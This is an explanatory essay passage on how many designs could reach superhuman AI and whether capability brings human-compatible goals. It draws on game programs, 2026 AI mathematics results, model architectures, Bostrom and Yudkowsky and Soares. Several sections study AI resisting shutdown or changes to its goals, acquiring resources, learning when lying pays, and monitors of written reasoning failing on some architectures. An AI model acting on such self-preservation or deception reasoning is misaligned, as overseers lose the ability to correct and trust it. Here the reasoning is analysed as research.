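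Yudkowsky conceded part of Ngo's example, accepting that a fairly shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the *abc* conjecture in number theory. The system could memorize a huge number of simple patterns through self-play and combine them with a very deep search. He did not expect this approach to work for science, where a system has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to test them.

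The theorems about world models are compatible with Ngo's prover, which would only have to model the statements and permitted steps that make up its environment. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes the related argument that people who say reasoning requires a world model confuse the information a system has with the computation it performs, since mathematics and logic have explicit rules and don't depend on experience of the physical world.

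Testing whether a prover's skill carries over to unfamiliar subjects, or studying how it finds its proofs, would be more informative than having it prove more theorems. A correct proof looks the same whether a shallow or a deep system found it, so more proofs would not settle the dispute.

### How common patterns fit with a vast space of minds

For two reasons, Yudkowsky's position is consistent with his essay on the space of possible minds, even though he warns there against any claim about all minds.

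Two systems can be alike at one level of description and differ at another. A steam engine and a jet engine obey the same thermodynamic limit on efficiency but share hardly any parts. Similarly, two minds could both search for effective actions while having different goals, emotions and internal machinery.

The other reason is that the essay covers every possible mind, whereas the argument with Ngo was about the minds that training is likely to produce. Yudkowsky said in the debate that his view ruled out very little in principle. He thought someone with enough knowledge could even build a superintelligence that believed two plus two was five. But he expected developers using current methods to find systems with the common pattern long before finding any exceptions.

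Combining the two views requires a very abstract shared pattern. If "searching for effective actions" includes AlphaZero's tree search, Kasparov's intuition and a network's single pass through its layers, researchers can infer little from it about what they would find inside a new system.

### The Rashomon set

Statisticians have a formal way to describe the opposite possibility, that many different models do a task equally well. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given class whose error lies within a chosen tolerance of the best:

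$$\{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

Here $F$ is the class of models, $L$ is the error, $f^*$ is the best model and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 compared the situation to Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Noise makes the set larger. Suppose a model has to answer yes-or-no questions, but a random share $\rho$ of the answers in the key are wrong. The best model always gives the true answer. Another model that disagrees with it on a share $q$ of the questions has an extra error of only

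$$q\,(1 - 2\rho)$$

because the faulty key sometimes rewards its mistakes. With a tolerance of one percentage point and a perfect key, models in the set can differ from the best on at most 1% of questions. If 40% of the key is wrong, they can differ on 5%. If half of it is wrong, every model scores the same. We should therefore expect more variety among good models where luck plays a large part, as in predicting which patients will fall ill again, than where the answers are exact.

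Adding harder tests shrinks the set of models that pass them all. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied far more on distorted images, such as pixelated ones.

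D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification, meaning that the training procedure and the usual test do not determine how the model will behave elsewhere. They also illustrate it with a simple model of an epidemic. Suppose people with one disease each infect 0.2 others a day for ten days, and people with another each infect 0.6 a day for two days. At first, cases of both diseases grow by about 10% a day, so researchers can't tell them apart from early case counts. But in the model, the first eventually infects about 80% of the population and the second about 31%.

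### What capability fixes and what it leaves open

Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only agents that cope with every change in their environment, so the image networks do not contradict it. Those networks scored equally on one kind of image but behaved differently when the images changed. A system with the wrong causal model can score well under one set of conditions, but it will fail if it is tested under enough different ones.

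So the more a system can do, the more constrained its knowledge and answers are, though how it produces those answers is much less constrained. The modular addition networks are the clearest example. Even those that got every possible sum right differed in the frequencies they used, and no harder test of addition could have distinguished them.

Limits on memory and time further narrow the possible designs. The enormous table of best actions would satisfy the theorems, but no computer could store one for chess, let alone for the physical world. A real system has to compress the information it uses, and the structure of the problem restricts how it can do so. The theorems about agents ignore these limits, but a proof that all capable systems must use similar algorithms would have to account for them.

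## How many routes to superhuman AI the cases support

The table below compares the cases so far.

| Domain | Successful designs | Independence | What they share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Alpha-beta search with a handcrafted formula; Monte Carlo search with a self-trained network | Two independent designs, until Stockfish began learning from Leela's data in 2021 | Search plus a way of scoring positions; information on material and king safety | How they combine scores, how many positions they need, where their judgment comes from |
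| Go | Monte Carlo search with a self-trained network | One design in many programs | Search method, training cycle, weakness to the cyclic attack | Type of network, cost of training |
| Two-player poker | Strategy prepared without a network; search with learned values | Different programs, common methods | CFR, randomizing, tracking of possible hands | Use of networks and of a stored strategy |
| Stratego | Self-play network with search over sampled arrangements | One design | | |
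| Modular addition | Several kinds of small network | Separate training runs, similar training methods | Waves of several frequencies that single out the answer | Frequencies, number of units in use |
| Language and vision | Many large models | Weak, because data and architectures overlap | Broad categories, which things are related | Exact distances, fine detail |

Only the game programs are clearly superhuman across their whole domain, so the firm evidence that different designs can reach superhuman performance comes from chess, with weaker evidence from poker.

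### Which features of a domain explain the variety

Four features of a domain might explain how many designs succeed in it: whether the rules are known, whether a computer can simulate the domain with little computation, whether any information is hidden, and whether a computer can check the result. Chess and Go are the same on all four, so none of these features can explain why chess, where people could write a usable scoring formula, has two independent designs and Go has one.

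Hidden information doesn't by itself reduce the number of successful designs, since poker has more than Go. Known rules and fast simulation let AlphaZero play 44 million practice games in nine hours. Nobody can run 44 million drug trials, so a design that needs that much practice can't succeed in medicine unless somebody first builds a good simulator. Known rules and fast simulation may explain why so many of the clearest superhuman results came from games.

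Automatic checking probably does increase the number of designs that work. Suppose a program finds a correct answer in one attempt out of a thousand, and a checker can recognize it. After $N$ independent attempts, the chance of having a correct answer is

$$1 - 0.999^N$$

If a program has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of finding at least one correct answer is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99% after 5,000. A checker can then identify the correct answer. Without a checker, the program has to choose one answer itself, and if it can't tell good from bad, its chance of being right is still one in a thousand. So a checker allows a poor method to succeed if there is enough computing power. The gain is smaller in practice, because a model that misunderstands a problem once will often misunderstand it again.

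### Two designs at the Mathematical Olympiad

Mathematics is a useful test because it has only some of the advantages of games. The rules are explicit, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. But there is no opponent to practice against, and the number of possible moves is unlimited, since a proof can introduce any new object or intermediate claim.

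AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, treated proving a theorem as a game. A position was the list of claims that still needed proof, a move was a step in Lean, and the program won when the list was empty. AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning. It practiced on about a million problems that another language model had translated from ordinary mathematical prose into formal statements. Each proof that Lean accepted became training material for harder problems.

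A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested a general language model that reasoned in words and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose. Both designs attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students:

| | AlphaProof and a geometry program, 2024 | Language models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the problems | Experts translated them into formal language | Original wording |
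| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Checking | Computer | Human graders |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score | 28 of 42, one point below gold | 35 of 42, gold |

Neither result was superhuman, since some students had perfect scores in both years. The comparison is also a poor test of the two designs, because the language models benefited from another year of general progress. In the summer of 2025, the start-up Harmonic also reached gold-medal level with a system that wrote its proofs in Lean, so the formal approach had not reached its limit.

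The two designs were less independent of each other than Deep Blue and AlphaZero were. AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model, so both designs had learned from mathematics that people wrote.

### Research mathematics in 2026

Olympiad problems have known solutions, but in 2026 language models began to solve famous open problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the start of this to May, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which is about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

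On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the equations can develop a singularity, a point where smooth motion breaks down, in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, they did about a hundred years of work for one agent. In October, the company released 706 significant results at once.

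On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more than people have ever written. Alpöge announced it without an accompanying paper and said it would fill more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several Lean checkers had verified every step.

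The two companies' projects were organized differently. OpenAI ran thousands of agents, while Alpöge steered the search himself. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with a simpler kind of mathematical problem, then switched to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a key suggestion for one of the later steps of the proof.

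Both projects relied on Lean. When Buckmaster first described his work with Alpöge in September, he released three results and held back a fourth because its check had not finished, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted. Researchers also have a growing incentive to choose Lean over other checkers. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that any lemma (an intermediate result) added to Lean's mathematical library remains available for later proofs, so Lean gets easier to use as more people use it.

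Less is public about the models themselves. OpenAI describes its own as internal, and leading companies rarely publish the architecture of their best models. Readers also can't tell from a finished Lean file how the model found the argument. It may have tested steps in Lean as it worked, as AlphaProof did, which would combine the two Olympiad designs. Or it may have reasoned in words and translated the result into Lean afterwards, which would be the language-model design with a check at the end.

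In either case, the range of approaches has narrowed. The best-known results of 2026 all came from language models, and Lean certified the largest of them. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, has drafted a proof of the hypothesis that is more than 900 pages long, but he says it is far from ready. Mathematics currently looks more like Go than like chess, because several teams use the same broad design in different ways.

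### Language models that are not standard transformers

Language models could still differ in internal structure. A standard transformer compares each word with every earlier word, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 words needs about 500,000 comparisons per layer, and one of 100,000 words needs about 5 billion.

A state-space model avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size. At word $t$, it updates the summary $h$ and computes an output $y$:

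$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ represents the new word, $A_t$ sets how much of the old summary to keep, $B_t$ sets what to add, and $C_t$ sets what to read out. A text of 100,000 words needs only 100,000 updates. But a summary of fixed size can't hold everything. If a long text contains a phone book followed by a question about one number, a transformer can look back at the entry, while a state-space model must have kept it in its summary.

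Hybrids use mostly state-space layers, plus a few attention layers for looking things up in the text. In 2024, researchers at Nvidia compared a transformer, a pure state-space model and a hybrid, each with 8 billion parameters and trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The pure state-space model matched the transformer on many tests but did worse when it had to copy from the text or learn from examples in it. The hybrid, in which only about 7% of the layers used attention, beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 percentage points on average. The researchers predicted that it would also generate text up to eight times faster than the transformer. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported similar gains for a related design with three fixed-memory layers for every attention layer.

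An ordinary language model produces one token after another, while a diffusion language model starts with blank or scrambled text and fills in many places at once over several rounds. Most diffusion language models still use a transformer, so they differ from ordinary ones more in procedure than in architecture.

Diffusion language models have not done as well as hybrids given the same amount of computation. Shen Nie and colleagues at Renmin University of China found in 2024 that diffusion models improved with scale about as fast as ordinary ones but needed about 16 times as much computation to predict text equally well. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion (2025) was much faster than its small model Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and about as good on several coding tests. However, it scored 40% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 57% for Flash-Lite.

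These comparisons show that a network made mostly of other parts can match a transformer at moderate size, but none of them involved the strongest models of their time. Hybrids also learn from the same kind of text as transformers, usually by predicting the next token, and go through the same later training. A hybrid and a transformer are therefore much less independent than the two chess designs, and could end up with similar abilities and faults.

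### How one method takes over a field

The first chess programmers also had a choice of methods, and *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) traces how they settled on one. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon described two approaches. Type A examines moves to a fixed depth, and Type B follows only promising lines, as people do. Shannon preferred Type B, but in his paper he worked out only Type A in detail, using minimax, the rule behind alpha-beta search.

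Minimax had practical advantages. It was so simple that a 1976 chess program fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. It still worked despite programming errors, and enthusiasts could improve one part without breaking the rest. It played better on faster computers, and chess tournaments and ratings made the progress easy to see. After a minimax program called Chess 4.0 won the main computer championship in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned Type B.

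AlphaZero is closer to Type B, because its policy network directs the search toward promising moves. An approach that programmers gave up in the 1970s therefore overtook the best minimax program in 2017. In the decades between, a survey of the top chess programs would have suggested that only Type A could work. Go and mathematics may also have neglected approaches that could work, but we can't assume that they do.

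A method can also become dominant because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker (2020) calls this "the hardware lottery" in her paper of the same name. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications that networks require. Progress came when researchers adapted graphics chips developed for games and animation. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

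Hooker expects specialized AI chips to strengthen this effect. A new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and pays off only if it stays in use for more than three years, so manufacturers optimize for already popular methods. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models, warning that hardware built for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion even if it would be better in the long run.

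Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. The argument shows that an unpopular method might be good, but not that any particular one is. Designers can also adapt an alternative method to existing chips. Mamba-2, the state-space method in Nvidia's hybrid experiment, was reformulated so that graphics chips could do most of its computation as matrix multiplication. Adapting a method this way gives it a better chance, but also makes it more like the methods it competes with.

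In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs and gained in the short term, but later lost to general methods that made better use of growing computing power. He cites chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. In his view, search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

Stockfish's developers eventually removed their handcrafted formula in favor of a network, which supports Sutton's argument. But Deep Blue, one of his examples, also contained a lot of chess knowledge. Some built-in structure has survived even in systems that learn. Sutton mentions convolution, which assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Leela's newest networks have a component for the geometry of the board, and KataGo's designer reduced the computation needed for training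 by a factor of about 50, partly by using features specific to Go.

Sutton and Hooker both give us reason to expect few methods to survive. If Sutton is right that methods survive because they scale, researchers elsewhere would probably arrive at the same ones. On Hooker's account, success depends on the available hardware, so different chips might have led to different methods. The evidence fits a mixture of the two. Hardware held neural networks back for decades, but they then succeeded in so many fields that luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

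Sutton's claim also allows for varied designs. Deep Blue relied on search, AlphaZero on search and learning, and language models mainly on learning. Because the claim fits all three, researchers can't use it to predict much about the internal structure of the next system.

### Bostrom's five paths

Bostrom considered a wider range of routes in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines or other intellects that greatly outperform people in virtually every field. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* and *SRG 4*, from an online discussion of the book, summarize the five paths it describes:

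- artificial intelligence
- whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a copy of it on a computer
- biological enhancement, for example by carrying out many rounds of embryo selection within a single human generation
- brain–computer interfaces
- better networks and organizations of people and machines

According to *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks only AI and brain emulation lead to superintelligence in the full sense, while enhancing human biology might produce a weak form. He thinks brain–computer interfaces are unlikely to produce superintelligence, because surgery is risky and the bottleneck is the brain's own processing, since the eyes already deliver nearly 10 million bits a second. An implant that removed this bottleneck would have to replace most of the brain, which would make it an AI.

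He also doubts that anyone could download knowledge directly from one brain to another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. If he is right, even members of one species who have the same abilities differ in how they represent concepts.

From the number of paths, Bostrom concludes that we can be more confident of reaching superintelligence eventually. This depends on how closely their prospects are linked. Suppose each of the five has a 30% chance of success. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

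$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

If the paths all depend on the same unknown, and so succeed or fail together, the probability is only 30%. A participant in the discussion of *SRG 4* objected that the paths are few and not independent, and some of Bostrom's own arguments support this. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he predicts that work on brain emulation would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before it produced a faithful copy of anyone. Better human brains would speed up computer science, so several of the paths lead back to AI.

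The links between the five paths make them weaker evidence than five separate chances would be, though not all the links lower the odds, since progress on one path can help another. The number of paths also depends on how finely one divides them. Bostrom's article in The Conversation gives a different list of five, which splits AI into brain-inspired, mathematical and brute-force approaches.

### From many routes in one domain to many routes in general

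An argument from the game programs to general AI needs four premises:

1. More than one independent design can be superhuman in a single domain.
2. The wider world resembles that domain in the features that allowed the variety.
3. Designs that succeed in separate domains can extend or combine into general systems.
4. Those general systems are feasible with the time, data and computing power that people have.

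Chess establishes the first premise. Go does not refute it, because a domain with one known design may have others that nobody has tried.

The second premise is much weaker. Games have known rules and exact results, while many important tasks, such as running a company or advising a government, have neither. The mathematical results have renewed the dispute over how much this matters. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself. He compares the result to a private company announcing a large stock of partly enriched uranium, which isn't ready for use in a weapon but could be enriched further. Williams thinks the skill might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems while struggling to plan a wedding.

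Their views are compatible for tasks whose results a computer can check. On other tasks, systems lose the advantage of unlimited attempts, and fewer designs may be good enough.

A small calculation shows what is at stake in the third premise. Imagine 100 designs and five domains, with 20 designs able to master each domain. If the same 20 succeed everywhere, there are 20 general routes. If success in one domain is unrelated to success in another, the expected number that master all five is

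$$100 \times 0.2^5 = 0.032$$

So every domain could have many routes to superhuman performance while almost no route works in all of them. The real cases are less extreme. Alpha-beta search worked in chess and Othello, but it failed in Go and does not suit poker. CFR worked in poker but can't handle Stratego. Networks trained through self-play have done well in all the board games and, combined with other methods, in poker and formal mathematics. Learning seems to carry over between domains much better than handcrafted knowledge.

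However, a general system does not have to master every domain by itself. A language model can run Stockfish when it needs a chess move and Lean when it needs to check a proof. This makes the third premise easier to satisfy, because designs that work in only one domain can serve as parts of a general system. Several general systems could also use the same tools and so inherit the same faults.

The fourth premise rules out some theoretical routes. Bostrom mentions AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that would be superintelligent if it had more computing power than any physical computer could supply.

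The human brain has broad abilities and is not a transformer, which is some direct evidence that general intelligence doesn't require one. But people are not superhuman, and engineers can't yet build a brain. Language models learned from what people wrote, so they are not an independent second case. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that more than one route to general superhuman AI is possible, but it doesn't show how many.

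### Possible routes and likely routes

Developers will probably take far fewer routes. Most of the effort on general systems now goes into language models that act as agents, with checkers and other tools attached. Hardware, existing software and recent success favor that choice. These systems still vary somewhat. For example, some use hybrids in place of standard transformers.

Forecasters need both numbers for different questions. The number of possible routes affects whether superhuman AI will arrive eventually, and whether progress would resume if the leading approach stalled. The number of routes people are pursuing affects when it will arrive. If all the major developers rely on one approach, a single obstacle or advance could change the timeline for all of them.

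Forecasts for mathematics underestimated AI progress. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. According to Williams, experienced forecasters put the chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026 at 10%. Counting possible routes to superhuman AI would not have helped them, because what surprised them was how quickly language models improved.

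A narrow field has a clear advantage for safety research because a method that works on transformers applies to most of the systems that matter now. Jenner and colleagues could find look-ahead in Leela's network because it keeps separate activity for each square of the board, and many tools for language models similarly rely on separate activity for each word. A state-space layer combines earlier words into one running summary, so researchers would need to adapt these tools. Methods that monitor a model's written reasoning step by step could also work less well on a diffusion model, which may fill in the conclusion before the argument.

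If many routes are possible, such methods could become outdated. How much warning researchers get depends partly on hardware. By Hooker's figures, a design that needs its own chips would take at least two or three years to appear at scale. A hybrid that runs well on existing chips could replace transformers in the next generation of models, and outsiders might notice little if the developer keeps its architecture secret.

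In The Conversation, Bostrom favors AI that developers derive from mathematical principles, because they would have to understand what they were building. He considers brain-inspired and brute-force methods less desirable, since both could succeed without that understanding. Today's language models combine enormous computing power with networks loosely inspired by the brain, so developers have taken a route that resembles the ones he favors less.

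Some safeguards do not depend on the architecture. Testers can measure what a system does without knowing how it works, but only in the situations they test. Lean's checkers verified the Riemann proof without any information about the network that helped write it. This kind of check would work equally well on the output of a hybrid, a diffusion model or a person, but only for claims that someone can state exactly.

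## Whether superhuman capability brings human-compatible goals

The number of possible designs would matter less for safety if every superhuman system ended up with human-compatible goals, which a powerful system could pursue without destroying what people care about. Such goals don't have to resemble human psychology. A system with no feelings might qualify if its only goal were to keep a power grid running. A love of conquest is very human, but it would not be compatible. Game programs are the easiest place to start, because engineers can change a program's goal and see whether it still plays well.

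### Game programs with altered objectives

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine versions that each change one main rule, using the same training settings throughout. Eight versions change which moves are legal. For instance, torpedo chess lets pawns advance two squares from anywhere on the board. The ninth changes only the objective. A player who stalemates the opponent, leaving them with no legal move but not in check, wins instead of drawing.

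Tomašev and colleagues estimated what each piece was worth, in pawns, from 10,000 fast games that AlphaZero played against itself in each version:

| Version | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate wins | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

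When stalemate became a win, the rook's value fell from 5.63 pawns to 4.76. The pawn probably became more valuable, since an extra pawn late in an ordinary game often fails to win only because the defender can reach stalemate. The openings hardly changed, and Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, judged the overall effect minor. Tomašev and colleagues had no other strong players of these versions of chess to test the programs against, but they think it reasonable to assume all the programs are about equally strong.

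Fairy-Stockfish, an offshoot of Stockfish, makes a much larger change. It plays more than 25 chess variants, including several forms of losing chess, in which each player tries to get rid of all their pieces. Its developer, Fabian Fichter, explained in *Fairy Stockfish*, a 2020 forum discussion, that he kept the variants out of the program's core, so that each one is "just data (as a set of rules)". Users can add a new game by describing it in a text file, without rebuilding the code.

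According to Fairy-Stockfish's *Playing strength*, the program is superhuman at shogi and xiangqi (Chinese chess) when it uses a neural network. It usually reaches master level even in games that users have just invented. The extra code for this flexibility slows it down, which makes it more than 100 Elo points weaker than Stockfish at ordinary chess.

The same search method works for ordinary chess, where the aim is to trap the enemy king, and for losing chess, where the aim is to give away all of one's pieces. The rules differ too, since in losing chess players must capture whenever they can and the king is an ordinary piece. In narrow systems like these, a program's strength does not appear to limit which goal it can pursue.

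### Why a general system may not have a goal that anyone can swap

Fichter can change Fairy-Stockfish's objective easily because the search has no built-in objective. The rules define a win, and the evaluation function estimates how close each side is to one. A network that has learned to evaluate ordinary chess would steer the search toward bad moves in losing chess, because it would score an extra queen as an advantage. Tomašev and colleagues' training method worked for every objective, but they likewise had to train AlphaZero again for each version of chess because each finished network was suited to only one.

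Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, expect general AI systems to be like the finished networks in this respect. They quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a system with a replaceable goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case that goal was replaced. Training usually produces better results when it adapts the whole network to its task. In Belrose and Pope's view, a general AI system has many habits that apply in different situations, and "goal" is a word people use to summarize the resulting behavior.

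They argue that even an explicit objective might not control what a system does overall. They imagine a hospital program that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the program considers enough plans, it will eventually find one that exploits a flaw in the estimates, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. But it would not blackmail the hospital's administrators, because nothing in its records of past operations would give such a plan an especially good score.

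The example is convincing for a program that only ranks plans by their resemblance to past cases. It is less convincing for a system trained on long real-world tasks, where success depends on overcoming unexpected obstacles. In *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such systems will act as if they want things because "want-like behavior helps with winning".

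Today's language models fall in between. A user can ask one to argue for either side of a debate, and it will switch objectives at once. But training produces its tendency to follow some instructions and refuse others, and a new instruction doesn't replace that tendency. If the deepest goals of a general system develop along with its abilities, developers can't write them in afterwards as Fichter can. They also can't assume those goals are arbitrary, because the same training shapes both the goals and the abilities.

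### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) is the best-known statement of the idea that capability and goals are independent. It describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so a system of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and his examples of possible ones include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever.

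He allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is hard to deny as a claim about what is logically possible, and the game programs illustrate it. In a footnote, Bostrom rejects the common reading of it as a practical claim, that developers are equally likely to end up with any goal or could choose whichever they liked. He says the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy, even for someone who knew how to build the rest of it. He thinks simple goals would be easier to build in than human-like ones.

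The logical claim rules out the argument that an AI must be benevolent because it is intelligent, but it doesn't show how likely a benevolent AI is. That likelihood depends on the training process. The game programs are poor evidence about it because their designers could define winning exactly, and nobody has a comparable definition of what people care about.

### Instrumental convergence

Systems with different final goals may still pursue some of the same intermediate goals, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. A system with the goal of calculating digits of pi and one with the goal of curing diseases can both do more if they keep running, so both have a reason to avoid being shut down. Each also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its final goal, because a future version with another goal would not finish the work. Both would also benefit from more computing power and materials.

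Instrumental convergence applies to a wide range of goals but not all of them, and chess shows this on a small scale. In all ten versions of chess that AlphaZero learned, the queen was worth the most, followed by the rook, the bishop, the knight and the pawn. Extra material helps under many different sets of rules, although no rule gives points for it. In losing chess, however, players want to get rid of their material.

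Capable systems could act alike without sharing any goal that matters to people. If two systems need the same power supply for different purposes, that shared need makes conflict between them more likely. The need for resources could also make a system dangerous even if its goal involves no hostility toward people. For example, a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could take the resources people live on.

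The danger depends on how much the goal requires. A system whose goal is to have ten paperclips on a shelf has much less reason to acquire vast resources than one whose goal is to have as many as possible, though it might still take precautions to protect its ten.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use one human drive to argue that superhuman AI will probably not share our values. Their reasoning, with the premise about humans spelled out, is as follows:

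1. Human drives such as curiosity do useful work, but a calculation can do the same work.
2. Many kinds of mind can therefore be effective without having human drives.
3. A mind that lacks such a drive has no reason to acquire it.
4. Of the many minds that could be effective, few care about humans.
5. So a superhuman AI will probably not care about humans unless its designers know how to make it do so.

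They claim that nobody has this knowledge yet, but they accept that designers who had it could build in human-like values. The third step would then work in people's favor, because an AI that already cared about humans would have no reason to stop.

The calculation that could replace curiosity is the value of information. Suppose a company can drill a well for $60 million, with a 50% chance of finding oil worth $100 million. Drilling loses $10 million on average, so the company should leave the well alone. If a test could reveal in advance whether there is oil, the company would drill only when there was. Its average gain would be

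$$0.5 \times (100 - 60) = 20$$

million dollars. The test is worth buying at any price below that, and the company does not need to find geology interesting.

One objection is that people often make discoveries they could not have predicted, such as finding buried treasure after poking at an odd patch of soil for no good reason. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a machine could notice how often such exploration proves useful and set aside time for it. It could always investigate strange noises but check odd patches of soil only when digging took little effort, then adjust the policy as results came in. Similarly, instead of getting bored, a system can calculate when to stop trying new options and settle on the best one so far.

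They argue that a mind without curiosity would not want to add it, even if it knew how enjoyable curiosity was. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to make as many titanium cubes as possible. It can correctly predict that if it changed itself to pursue happiness, it would be glad of the change but would make fewer cubes, so it refuses. For the same reason, people would refuse a pill that made them care only about titanium cubes, no matter how satisfied they would be afterwards.

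This part of the argument is persuasive, but it concerns a mind that already has a fixed goal and can choose its own design. A network in training can't make that choice. People probably acquired curiosity because it was useful, and came to value it for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that language models may similarly pick up useful strategies as final goals. They think a capable AI might later replace an inefficient drive with a calculation, but by their own reasoning, a system that valued discovery for its own sake would have a reason to protect that drive.

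The curiosity argument also doesn't establish by itself that AI would be dangerous, because an AI could lack curiosity, joy and humor and still have goals that leave people safe. To conclude that AI would be dangerous, Yudkowsky and Soares need the separate premise that few effective minds care about humans, or at least that few have goals that would spare them.

### Would cooperation make an AI honest?

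Cooperation might seem more likely than curiosity to develop in every capable system. An AI that lied and cheated would get a bad reputation and lose opportunities to trade, so perhaps any intelligent AI would come to value fairness.

Reputation gives a selfish agent a reason to behave honestly. Suppose a trader can gain $500 by cheating a customer who brings in $100 a year. Ignoring interest, honesty earns more if the customer, treated honestly, would stay for more than five years. But the trader can work this out without caring about the customer, and would gain more by cheating if the customer had nothing left to offer or would never find out. An AI much more powerful than people might have little to gain from trading with them. Several such systems could cooperate with each other and leave people out.

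Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* why people nevertheless developed real honesty. Everything natural selection passed on had to fit into a genome of about 750 megabytes, which has no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Our ancestors also needed to look honest before they were clever enough to judge which lies would work. A simple way for natural selection to make people look like good friends was to make them actually be good friends.

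Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly making small adjustments to their parameters, can store far more detail than a genome can, so a network could learn when honesty is useful without coming to value it. Even evolution seldom produces human-like kindness; male lions, for example, routinely kill cubs fathered by other males.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay on the book, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution and offer no theory that data could refute. The analogy does leave a lot open. Gradient descent also favors simple solutions to some degree, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. For example, the modular addition networks first memorized their training sums and later switched to a general method. Researchers would have to test whether real honesty is simpler for a network than a set of rules about when to lie.

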